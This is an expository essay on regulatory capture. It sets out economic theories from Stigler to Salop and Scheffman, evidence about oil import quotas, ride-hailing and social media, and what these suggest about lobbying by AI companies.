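# Regulatory capture in ride-hailing, social media and oil, and what it shows about AI governance

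## What regulatory capture is and why these three industries are compared with AI

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the public rules that govern them in ways that benefit the firms and harm the public. Economists, historians and political scientists have argued about it since the 1950s, at first mostly in relation to railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. In the last few years the phrase has become common in arguments over artificial intelligence, where people use it both for companies that ask for regulation and for companies that fight it.

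*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) adopts the legal scholar Julia Black's definition of regulation as an organised and intentional attempt to manage other people's behaviour to solve a collective problem. This includes statutes, licences and the orders of government agencies. Lobbying means trying to persuade the officials who write or enforce the rules. A company can lobby through its own staff or through a trade association that represents many firms in one industry, and in most democracies this is legal and ordinary.

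An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm trying to start selling there. A barrier to entry is a cost or legal condition that deters entrants. Some barriers are close to bans. George Stigler pointed out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes, had not let in a single new trunk airline (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) since its creation in 1938. Other barriers are just expenses. If a compulsory safety audit costs $1 million a year, a firm with sales of $1 billion spends 0.1% of them on it, while a firm with sales of $2 million spends half. The audit hurts the small firm whether or not anyone meant it to. To avoid this, lawmakers often exempt small firms by setting a threshold, a level of size, spending or computing power above which a rule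 applies.

### Two senses of capture

In the narrow sense of capture, which goes back to Stigler's article, established firms obtain regulation that protects them from new competitors. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought regulation was normally "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Capture in this sense creates or preserves rules rather than removing them.

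Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture in the broad sense as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism. Weak rules or no rules at all can qualify. Several of the mechanisms they list are familiar, such as private meetings, campaign donations, and jobs in industry for former officials. Others are harder to see. A company can withhold information that a regulator needs, or steer the discussion towards problems it prefers. Officials can pick up the industry's assumptions because they know and admire the people who run it, which scholars call cultural capture. Companies can also influence government indirectly, through academics or journalists.

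According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI governance use "regulatory capture" in the narrow sense, while modern academic work has moved to the broad one. So two people can agree that AI companies are capturing their regulators even if one is worried about licences that would shut out start-ups and the other about lobbying that leaves no rules at all.

Both parts of the broad definition have to hold, so influence alone is not capture. Regulators need the technical knowledge that firms have, and a company that persuades a legislature to pass a rule that serves the public well has not captured it. In practice, good and bad influence come together. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful expert information mixed with points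 that suited the company.

A bad rule alone is not capture either, since governments can make mistakes without industry influence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, then the US broadcasting regulator, decided not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. This limited competition for existing stations, and capture theorists later treated the decision as a model case. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* recounts what David Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the historical record. Radio engineers had worried about interference from new channels, manufacturers had worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs had objected to losing more of the spectrum to commercial stations. Broadcasters disagreed with one another, and some were the wider band's strongest supporters.

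That radio study comes from *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss (2014), who set a stricter test for capture than Wei and colleagues do. They require that an industry consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest through its own intent and action, so accidental benefits to firms do not count. Under their test, anyone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest is, in a way that others could disprove, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The evidence should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closer than any other American case to meeting this standard, but even there they call part of the proof elusive.

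Almost nothing passes this test, so it may be of little use. Wallach is sceptical of trying to diagnose capture at all. He argues that the word "capture" lets accusers avoid explaining why a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. That seems true of a lot of public argument, and it is a reason to break the charge into smaller claims that people can check one at a time.

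### The four questions

Four questions do this, and they are the same four for an oil quota, a taxi law or an AI bill:

1. Who asked for the rule?
2. Did the asking change the law?
3. Did the rule keep rivals out?
4. Did the public lose by it?

Capture in the narrow sense means that incumbents asked for a rule, got it because they asked, and used it to keep rivals out at the public's expense. If all of this is true except that the rule kept rivals out, it is capture only in the broad sense. A "rule" here can also be an exemption or a repeal, since firms lobby for those too.

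Whether the public lost is the hardest question to settle, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation alone. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of loss. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a completely new regime. It is weak when industry influence has reduced the benefits of a rule but the public still gains on balance. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If so, proof that an industry skewed a rule in its favor is usually a reason to repair the rule, and much less often a reason to scrap it.

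The questions also help separate four kinds of conduct that people tend to group under the word "capture". One is raising barriers against rivals, which is what Stigler had in mind and what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture.

Corrosive capture is the weakening of regulation, which can happen through thinner rules, weak enforcement or preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally supervised banks and savings institutions.

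Breaking the law is not regulatory capture, because the law itself stays the same. Capture becomes possible only if the firms that broke the law later get it rewritten to suit them.

Finally, some rules favour large firms that opposed them. The American textile industry fought federal limits on cotton dust in its mills all the way to the Supreme Court, and lost. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that the large firms, having paid to comply, had stopped asking for changes. He presumed that the cost of compliance was keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss are not convinced, because inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing any American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking. Still, the general sequence seems common. The economist Sam Peltzman, writing in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), argues that industries often, perhaps mainly,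 resist new regulation and then play a prominent part in running it once they are stuck with it.

### Oil, ride-hailing and social media

AI companies face two opposite accusations of regulatory capture. Some members of Congress suspect Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of using safety concerns to shut out competitors, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) accuses the large AI companies of ignoring existing laws and lobbying to keep new ones weak.

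Most laws written specifically for AI are too new to show how they affect a market, so people argue from industries with a longer record. Third Bit's short essay *Regulatory Capture* discusses the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the agency that was supposed to oversee offshore drilling, then turns to the prospects for AI regulation. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought AI companies might copy Uber, whose approach the expert summed up as "let's just disrupt the taxi commissions and then they have to legalize us". Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales write in their introduction to the ProMarket collection that nobody can still see regulation as purely benevolent, and their first example is Facebook asking for regulation.

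Oil is a mature industry, with a few very large companies and many small producers and refiners, and American governments protected it for decades. From the 1920s, federal tax law let producers deduct a fixed percentage of their revenue. State agencies, above all the Texas Railroad Commission, limited how much oil each well could pump, which held prices up. From 1959 to 1973, federal quotas restricted imports, which Stigler estimated cost the country $5 billion or more a year. For much of the time since, oil companies have resisted rules on drilling and the climate, so the industry offers examples of both barriers to competition and weakened rules.

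Ride-hailing companies let passengers book a private driver through a phone app. When Uber and Lyft, the two largest in the United States, entered the market, taxi owners already had the sort of protection that Stigler described. Many large cities capped the number of cabs, set the fares and required special licences. Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010, and within a few years both companies had drivers without taxi licences on the road in many cities, sometimes despite orders to stop. The companies then lobbied state legislatures for laws that created a new legal category, the transportation network company (TNC). Many of these laws used preemption to override city rules. Within a few years, Uber and Lyft had gone from outsiders breaking the rules to incumbents operating under laws they had helped to write.

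Social media companies grew with little regulation. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, eight years before Facebook started, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Older laws also applied, but agencies were slow to enforce them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of housing advertisements that Facebook let landlords target by race, and blamed the delay on enforcers' lack of staff and technical understanding. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, publicly called for new rules for the internet. People still disagree about whether he wanted to fix a problem, improve the company's reputation, or impose costs on smaller rivals.

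### What each kind of evidence can answer

A private document can be good evidence of intent without proving much else. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. Testing that prediction requires examining the commission's decisions.

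Statistical studies tend to have the opposite gap. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental regulation weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South, and concluded that regulation had become "a predatory device". Their numbers are evidence of the rules' effect on the market, but they do not show that anybody designed the rules to have that effect. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Statistical studies can compare many bills or many states, and so estimate whether lobbying tends to change laws and whether those laws tend to reduce entry, but they are much weaker on any single episode.

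Statutes and programme records show what a rule required and who received what under it, but seldom why legislators voted for it. A firm's public call for regulation is weak evidence of what it wanted, since, as Wei and colleagues note, many companies that support AI regulation in public are far less supportive in private. Official inquiries are often the best source on influence, because investigators who can summon witnesses and demand documents can sometimes trace a company's request to the official who granted it. But governments usually open inquiries after a scandal, so the cases they investigate are not typical.

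Economic theory can explain why a firm would gain from a rule, but that is evidence only of motive. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder case in which neighbours heard a son arguing bitterly with his father a few days before the father's death. The police would be right to investigate the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

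## Why an established firm may want regulation: the economic theory

For most of the twentieth century, economists thought governments regulated to correct market failures, such as a monopoly or a factory polluting a river. Stigler instead saw regulation as a product that firms want and politicians supply in return for votes, campaign money and jobs. Firms value it because a government can compel people in ways no company can, such as by taxing them or forbidding them to sell things.

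### What an industry can ask for

The simplest thing a firm can ask of government is cash. Stigler counted $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies to American airlines up to 1968, which they received whether or not they carried mail.

An industry can also ask the government to control entry. Trucking companies that carried other people's goods between states needed a federal licence. The number of licensed carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew greatly. By the late 1960s, the government was receiving more than 5,000 licence applications a year.

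An established firm may also want regulation that affects other industries' products. Butter producers would like people to eat less margarine, which is a substitute for butter, and more bread, which goes with it. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, describe what the butter lobby achieved. A federal law of 1886 put a heavy tax on coloured margarine that lasted until 1950, and some rules made restaurants that used margarine say so on signs with letters at least two inches high.

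The last request is for price-fixing. Even when entry is controlled, existing firms can expand. Stigler pointed out that a trucking company with one licence can put more trucks on the road. Existing firms can also still undercut one another, and a legal minimum price stops them.

### Why a barrier beats a subsidy

An industry might not want cash, even though it looks like the best of these because a firm can spend it on anything. Stigler used the oil import quotas to show why. He estimated that $2.5 billion a year in cash would have pleased the industry as much as the quotas, which cost the country $5 billion.

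He argued that if the government pays refiners, more people will go into refining, and the existing firms will have to share the money with them. A quota keeps the benefit among firms already in the business. He thought leading American universities had made the mistake of seeking federal research money without finding a way to keep other universities from claiming it.

Rasmusen and Zupan illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example. One firm makes a product for $2 a unit. Customers will buy two units at $6, and half a unit more for every dollar off the price. Without competitors, the firm charges $6 and earns $8. Ten other firms with the same costs are ready to enter, and if they do, competition drives the price down to $2 and profit to zero. If the government then pays every producer $1 a unit, competition pushes the price down to $1. Taxpayers spend $4.50, customers get a cheaper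 product, and the original firm still earns nothing. If the government instead bans entry, taxpayers pay only for enforcement and the firm keeps its $8 profit.

Cash subsidies do suit an industry that newcomers cannot easily join. American oil producers owned land with oil under it, which an entrant could not create. Stigler thought they would have been as happy with a tariff or a payment as with import quotas, and that if only their interests had counted, the government would have auctioned the quotas. Instead it gave them away to refiners, which he took as a sign that the programme served refiners too.

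### How a small group beats a large one

Stigler believed that a direct and well-informed vote would have defeated the oil quotas. But $5 billion a year, spread across the American population of 1970, comes to about $25 a person. For most people, the time needed to find out how the quotas worked and where each candidate stood on them was worth more than that, and a single vote would not have changed the result. A refiner with millions at stake had a strong reason to learn the details.

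Elections make this worse because they happen rarely and each vote covers many issues at once. A voter who dislikes oil quotas may still support a candidate who favours them, for their views on schools or war. So politicians seldom lose office for granting an industry a favour that costs each voter a little, while an industry they refuse will work to replace them.

Every firm in an industry benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each is tempted to let the others pay. A few large firms can solve this problem more easily than thousands of small ones. Stigler acknowledged that this was only a plausible conjecture, since economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He also thought an industry could be too small to afford politics unless its members lived close together in a thinly populated district.

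Even an industry that gets the regulation it wants gains less than it would from a well-run cartel (a group of firms that agree to keep prices high). Small firms have votes and local representatives, so they win more than their share. In the first six months of the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. Regulatory procedure also adds costs. One study that Stigler cited found that paperwork and delay made natural gas 5 to 6% more expensive where a federal commission had to review the price. Politics also gives outsiders influence. Broadcasters would have earned most if television channels had been concentrated in the most profitable places, but regulators spread them over many smaller communities.

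### The truck test

Stigler looked for evidence in the limits that every American state had put on truck weights by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways but were much less of a threat on long journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Farmers owned nearly a million trucks and had political weight, so he expected looser limits where farms had more trucks. Since heavy vehicles damage poor roads, he also expected looser limits in states with good ones. He fitted this equation:

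weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average rail haul in miles) + d × (percentage of highways with a high-quality surface)

All three factors were related to the weight limits in the direction he expected. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. The equations accounted for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits and a quarter in the six-wheel limits. He called all three factors statistically significant, but in his own table road quality has a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of only 1.15 in the six-wheel equation, below the usual threshold of about 2.

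The road result is also awkward for Stigler, because a government protecting the public's highways would produce the same pattern. Concern for the public might explain the rail result too. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat an objection that Daniel Carpenter raised in 2013. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls, because goods travel further, and they also have fewer people for a heavy truck to hit. Such states could reasonably allow heavier trucks without any pressure from railways.

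Stigler also mentions a rule that is harder to explain away. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, where it competed with the trains, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The number of stations a truck serves does not change the strain its load puts on a bridge.

His other test was weaker. He asked whether states licensed an occupation earlier when it had more members, or when more of them lived in big cities, where organising is easier. Across 11 occupations, from embalmers to lawyers, more than half of the estimates were not significant. When he pooled the occupations, he found a clear result for city living but none for size. States with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets, which fits the theory because vets' customers were farmers, who could organise against licensing.

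### Why no group gets everything

In Stigler's account the political contest is rather like an auction with one winner. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, worked out the mathematics and found that a sensible politician would not run it that way. He assumed a regulator who wants the largest possible majority, M. Higher profits (π) bring support from producers, and a higher price (p) loses support among consumers. Profit itself depends on the price. The best price for the regulator is the one at which

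M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

The left side is the support gained from the extra profit that a slightly higher price would bring, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. If consumers object at all, the right side is above zero, so dπ/dp must be too, which means profit would still rise if the price did. The regulator therefore sets a price below the one a monopolist would choose.

The subsidy example shows why. The monopolist earns $8 at a price of $6. Cutting the price to $5.80 costs the firm two cents in total and is worth 41 cents to its customers. A regulator who cares even slightly about customers' votes will make that cut, and will keep cutting until the next cut would lose as much support among producers as it gains among customers. As long as producers' support is worth something, the regulator will not normally cut the price all the way to cost.

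Peltzman predicted from this that regulation would be most attractive to politicians in industries that start out either very competitive or monopolised, because moving the price to the middle gains them most there. This would explain why American governments regulated railways and telephones, which were close to monopolies, and taxis, trucks and barbers, which were competitive. He admitted that it does not explain why they left so many competitive shops and factories alone. He also expected regulators to lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms.

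### Gaining from a rule that costs money

An established firm benefits from a licence that keeps newcomers out and costs the firm little. It may also benefit from a safety standard or testing requirement that it must pay for itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one large firm and a fringe of small ones. A rule that raises the small firms' costs makes them sell less, which lets the large firm charge more. The large firm gains if, at its existing level of sales, the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost.

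In this invented example, customers buy a million units a year at $10, and 100,000 fewer for each dollar the price rises. Small firms together supply half of those units, and 100,000 more or fewer for each dollar the price rises or falls. One large firm supplies the other half at a cost of $7.50 a unit, and $10 is its most profitable price. A new rule then requires a test that costs the large firm 50 cents a unit and the small firms $2 a unit.

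If the large firm went on selling 500,000 units, the price would settle at $11. It rises by only half of the small firms' extra cost because some customers stop buying. The large firm's margin grows from $2.50 to $3, since it collects a dollar more and spends 50 cents. It can do slightly better still by selling more at a lower price:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 | $10.75 |
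| Large firm's cost per unit | $7.50 | $8.00 |
| Large firm's sales | 500,000 | 550,000 |
| Small firms' sales | 500,000 | 375,000 |
| Large firm's profit | $1.25 million | $1.51 million |

In this market, the large firm breaks even if the test costs it $1 a unit. If the test had cost every firm $2 a unit, the large firm would have lost money and should have fought the rule. No firm would gain if customers all refused to pay more, because the price could not rise.

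Raising competitors' costs has advantages over the better-known tactic of selling below cost until they go bankrupt. The firm does not have to lose money first, and its competitors do not have to leave the market. Salop and Scheffman mention a case in which a large coal producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages across the industry through a wage agreement, which hurt small, labour-intensive mines more than large mechanised ones.

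In a follow-up paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman found that such a rule could raise or lower total welfare, even without counting any safety or health benefit. If the large firm is much more efficient than the small ones, shifting production to it saves resources, and this can outweigh the harm to customers. They also constructed a case in which the price fell.

This makes a firm's position on a rule difficult to interpret. A company that points to the high cost of complying with a regulation has not shown that it would be worse off, because that depends on the cost to its competitors. The company could equally expect to lose money and support the rule anyway.

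### Bootleggers and Baptists

It is hard for a firm to win public support for a law by arguing that the law would raise its profits. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how firms get around this problem, and Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, retells his story in the ProMarket collection. In the American South in the early twentieth century, Baptists campaigned openly for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly supported the same laws because the legal shops would have to close on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, which the bootleggers could not have done.

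Dudley sees the pattern in Amazon's support for a higher federal minimum wage, which she thinks would hurt smaller competitors most. She reads the car makers' support for tighter fuel-economy standards in 2009 similarly, since a single national standard spared them from having to meet different state ones. She infers both motives from who would gain, and cites no document in which Amazon or the car makers gave them as reasons.

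Even if the inference is right and the backer is entirely selfish, that does not make the rule a bad one. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the same White House office from 2009 to 2012, imagines airlines that already treat their passengers well and want the government to require it of everyone, so that cheaper airlines cannot undercut them. Their motive is to reduce competition, but the requirement might leave passengers better off or worse off. As Sunstein says, finding out means comparing its costs with its benefits. Likewise, the bootlegger's profits are no argument against the Baptist's case, because any harm from Sunday drinking did not depend on who sold the drink.

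When a firm backs a rule out of self-interest, that is still a good reason to check the rule's details. Dudley worries that firms use the public-spirited argument to influence the design, so that a rule with a sound purpose ends up exempting existing plants or requiring paperwork that only a large legal department can handle. If a cheaper design would protect the public just as well, the extra burden needs an explanation.

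### How the theory has fared

Sunstein calls Stigler's central claim, that regulation normally serves the industry it governs, "false, even a kind of fairy tale". He lists seven federal rules from his time in government and says the regulated parties opposed most of them. Car companies, for example, fought the 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras, which the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein also objects to Stigler's use of the word "acquired" to describe how industries get their regulation. He argues that nobody buys a regulation, and that Stigler did not distinguish between persuading a legislature and persuading an agency.

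Sunstein chose his examples to defend work he had taken part in. Daniel Carpenter, who thinks Stigler was largely wrong, nevertheless says in the same collection that these are mostly not the sort of rules Stigler had in mind, which were whole systems of licences, quotas and price controls. Carpenter's own example is more damaging to Stigler's theory because it does concern entry to a market. American laws of 1938 and 1962 made it much more expensive to start selling a new medicine. The established drug companies stood to gain most from these laws but, according to Carpenter, fought both "tooth and nail". If firms can misjudge or disregard their own advantage so badly, a theory based on what they ought to want will often mispredict their behaviour.

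Deregulation is another difficulty for the theory. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had removed much of the airline and trucking regulation he had used as evidence. Peltzman saw part of this process in 1971, when he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on an interagency committee on transport reform. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting and told the committee to drop the idea. He said that most of the 435 representatives had a few truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts, and that his members were frightened of them. The plan went no further. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation was high and the government was paying for bankrupt railways. He told his advisers to have a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months, and within about five years everything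 on the committee's old list had become law.

The 1971 half of the story fits Stigler's argument about small groups almost perfectly. The other half shows that such a group can lose once the cost of pleasing it becomes large and visible enough. Richard Epstein, a law professor, proposes in the ProMarket volume that visibility decides most of these contests. In his account, popular pressure overwhelms industry on famous issues, while industry does well on small amendments that nobody else is watching.

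The study that led Stigler to ask what regulation was for has also been overturned. In 1962 he and Claire Friedland reported that regulating electricity companies had made no difference to prices. Lancieri and Zingales note in the collection's closing essay that later research found regulation had been keeping electricity prices down.

Carrigan and Coglianese are more critical of the article's most famous sentence than of the article as a whole. They note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that his statistics treated influence as a matter of degree, measured through weight limits on trucks. They think later researchers should also treat influence this way, because no agency belongs completely to an industry. On the evidence so far, this seems the right way to use the theory. It is good at identifying who has a motive to seek regulation, and fairly good at explaining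 occupational licences and price controls, but much worse as a general account of where regulation comes from.

### Why the theory cannot settle a particular case

In a 1975 passage that Carpenter quotes, Stigler later went further and advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from its results. By this rule, if a law benefits the large firms, it was intended to benefit them.

Carpenter calls this a logical error, and he has built a mathematical model to show why. In the model, a drug regulator cares only about patients. It has years of data on the old companies' products and almost none on those of new companies. A careful regulator will be less certain about the newcomers and will make them wait longer. The old firms therefore get faster approvals decade after decade, just as they would if they had bought them. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the US Food and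 Drug Administration's behaviour much better than Stigler's did.

Harmful rules can also have innocent causes. The economist Andrei Shleifer gives the example of the European Union's purchase of Covid-19 vaccines. He argues that the officials in charge saw their job as getting the best price, and they got it, but the contracts they signed let suppliers serve higher bidders first. He blames narrow incentives and calls the result incompetence rather than capture.

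Lancieri and Zingales suggest judging a rule by whether the industry complains about it. A rule that really protects consumers must hurt the industry a little, so if the industry doesn't complain, the rule either does nothing or helps the industry. This test is quick and easy to apply, since lobbying records and public comments are easy to count. But the drug companies complained about laws that helped them. A firm like the large one in the worked example might also complain about the 50 cents, sincerely or not, even though its smaller competitors were the ones in trouble. A researcher therefore has to check, at the very least, which firms are complaining.

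Their fuller test calls for a reason to expect capture in that industry, evidence that the policy harmed the public and helped the industry, and a clear sign of how the industry got its way, such as jobs for former regulators or control over the information officials saw. Carpenter and Moss set a similar standard but also ask for evidence of intent. Carpenter now wonders whether scholars should give up the word "capture", because critics use it so readily for any decision that disappoints them.

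Karthik Ramanna, who teaches public policy at Oxford, doubts that even a careful test can work. If an investigator can prove that an industry paid for a rule, he says, that is corruption, and few firms are careless enough to leave such proof. Subtler influence depends on what officials believe, and judging whether those beliefs are wrong requires an agreed idea of the public interest, which people do not have. He compares capture to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. He overstates the difficulty, since firms do leave letters, minutes and emails behind, and courts and parliaments sometimes obtain them. But he is right that the economic theory cannot supply the missing proof. The theory could make a good case that import quotas suited oil refiners better than cash, but Stigler's article cites no record of a refiner asking for them.

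## Oil import quotas, 1959 to 1973: programme records and cost estimates

Stigler's main example of regulation that suited an industry was the American oil import quotas, but he described them only briefly. Presidential proclamations, agency reports and White House papers record who received what in much more detail. The quotas grew out of production limits that the oil states had introduced a generation earlier.

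### Production limits

Under American law, oil belonged to whoever pumped it up, even if it had flowed from beneath a neighbour's land. This was called the rule of capture, and it is unrelated to regulatory capture. The rule gave every landowner a reason to drill before the neighbours did, and a large discovery could flood the market. In the early 1930s, drillers in the vast East Texas field marked out nearly 200 new well sites in one week.

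State governments responded with prorationing. The Federal Trade Commission's preliminary staff report *The Petroleum Industry* (1973) explains how it worked. A state agency (in Texas, the Railroad Commission) determined how fast each well could pump without wasting oil. It estimated how much oil buyers would take and cut the wells' allowances until total output matched that amount. If buyers wanted only half of what the wells could efficiently produce, the agency limited them to half, which kept the price from falling. The five states with such limits in the early 1970s produced 74% of American oil, and Texas alone produced 36%.

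Producers who pumped more than their allowance could still sell the extra across a state line until 1935, when Congress passed the Connally "Hot Oil" Act, which banned interstate shipments of oil produced in breach of state limits. In a clause of their agreement on oil, the states declared that the limits were for conservation and not for fixing prices. The attorney general was supposed to check every year that this was true, but by 1973 the federal government had never used the clause.

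Cicchetti and Gillen (1973) point out in *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program* that prorationing limits applied to each well separately, so some low-cost wells stood idle while high-cost ones pumped. Defenders of prorationing replied that it ultimately recovered more oil.

Prorationing could hold up the price only if refiners had nowhere else to buy. Until 1948 the United States exported more oil than it imported, so foreign oil did not threaten the price. Then companies made huge discoveries in Venezuela and the Middle East, and refiners could import cheaper oil whenever Texas cut its output.

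### From voluntary to compulsory quotas

In 1955 the government asked companies to cut oil imports from outside the Western Hemisphere by 7%, and in 1957 it gave each importer a voluntary quota. Many companies ignored the quotas, which carried no penalty. Firms that had never imported oil applied to do so. The quotas covered only crude oil, so companies brought in partly refined oil instead, and imports of it rose by 6,700% in a year.

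In early 1959, the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization advised President Eisenhower that imports threatened to impair national security, which was the legal test for restricting them. Time's *Oil* reported that the office wanted a compulsory limit of about a million barrels a day. Eisenhower announced the Mandatory Oil Import Program on 10 March.

The U.S. Tariff Commission's *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973) traces the programme through its 24 proclamations. East of the Rocky Mountains, imports of crude oil and most oil products could not exceed 9% of demand. In 1962 President Kennedy changed the limit to 12.2% of domestic production. West of the mountains, where production was falling, companies could import enough to fill the gap between local supply and demand.

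### What an import right was worth

The government gave refiners free rights, which the industry called tickets, to import crude oil. A refiner could not sell a ticket but could trade the oil imported with it. If foreign oil cost $2.25 a barrel on the coast and American oil cost $3.50, a refiner in Kansas could import a barrel for $2.25 and swap it with a coastal refinery for a barrel of American oil. The Kansas refiner saved $1.25 a barrel, less whatever the coastal refinery charged for the swap. According to the Tariff Commission, one explanation for the ban on sales is that officials did not want to admit publicly that the rights were worth money.

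Federal Trade Commission staff estimated that American oil prices were $1.25 to $1.50 a barrel above world prices in the years before 1973, and thought the quotas caused most of the gap. Applying the lower figure to Stigler's table for the second half of 1959 gives a rough idea of what the tickets were worth to a hypothetical refinery at each end of the scale. The amounts are only illustrative because the price gap comes from later years.

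| | Small refinery | Large refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Oil processed per day | 5,000 barrels | 300,000 barrels |
| Share it could import | 11.4% | 3.8% |
| Import rights per day | 570 barrels | 11,400 barrels |
| Value per year at $1.25 a barrel | $260,000 | $5.2 million |
| Value per barrel processed | 14 cents | 5 cents |

The small refinery gained three times as much per barrel, but the large one received 20 times as much money in total. Both still had to buy most of their oil at the higher American price. The larger gain from the quotas went to the owners of American wells, who received about $1.25 extra for every barrel they sold.

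### Who wanted quotas and who opposed them

Independent producers, which pumped oil in the United States and owned none abroad, stood to gain most from the quotas. Bohi and Russell, in *Continuity and change in oil import policy*, conclude that the push for quotas came from the interests that directly benefited. They also describe the Eisenhower administration as reluctant, at least in public. The independents' trade association was still arguing for high prices in the early 1970s. It told a congressional committee that American production would fall to 5.25 million barrels a day by 1975 if the price at the well dropped to $2 a barrel. The government forecast 8.2 million at the same price.

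The quota shrank the market for the large international companies' foreign oil. Stigler noted that in 1959 the largest refineries could import only about three-quarters of what the voluntary plan had allowed them. Bohi and Russell found that officials then settled almost every dispute against these companies, which had to share the imports with inland refiners, chemical firms and newcomers. They concluded that the oil industry was politically powerful, but that the large international companies did not hold that power.

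The Federal Trade Commission staff report held that the major oil companies profited. These companies also pumped a lot of American oil, and the tax code encouraged them to take their profits from crude production. For many years a producer could deduct 27.5% of its crude oil revenue before paying tax, while refining profits had no such allowance. A company that pumped more than 77% of the oil it refined therefore gained from a higher crude price even if it could not raise its petrol prices. Standard Oil of New Jersey pumped 87% in 1969, though the allowance had begun to shrink by then. The oil industry disputed many of the report's conclusions. But a company can lose on its foreign oil and gain on its American oil, so the staff may be right that the majors profited even if Bohi and Russell are right about who had influence.

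The lobbying is easiest to see in the exceptions to the quotas. Chemical companies, which use oil to make plastics and other products, complained that the quotas raised their costs and hurt their exports. After a persistent campaign, they got their own import rights in 1965. Phillips Petroleum made a private agreement with the Interior Department to invest about $220 million in Puerto Rico in return for the right to import 50,000 barrels a day there. Leon Hess, the founder of Hess Oil, lobbied openly for a similar deal in the Virgin Islands and won it over a rival company. The Tariff Commission found no published explanation of why he was chosen.

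The main opponents of the quotas were consumers in New England, which had no oil of its own and depended heavily on heating oil. In 1969, one of the region's senators complained in the Congressional Record that the industry had fought plans for a refinery at Machiasport, Maine. By then, 26 senators had joined the wider argument over the quotas.

### What the quotas cost

Stigler did not show how he reached his figure of $5 billion or more a year. The same number appears in a White House memorandum about the Cabinet Task Force on Oil Import Control, which President Nixon set up in 1969 under George Shultz, the Secretary of Labor. In *Memorandum From C. Fred Bergsten of the National Security Council Staff*, Bergsten told Henry Kissinger that the Task Force's plan would benefit consumers by perhaps $5 billion a year.

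The plan's first step was to lower the American price of $3.30 a barrel by about 10%. Americans used about 14.75 million barrels a day, so saving 33 cents a barrel would save them only $1.8 billion a year. Even the 25% reduction that Shultz eventually wanted would save about $4.4 billion. The $5 billion figure therefore looks more like an estimate of what consumers would gain if the restrictions were removed entirely.

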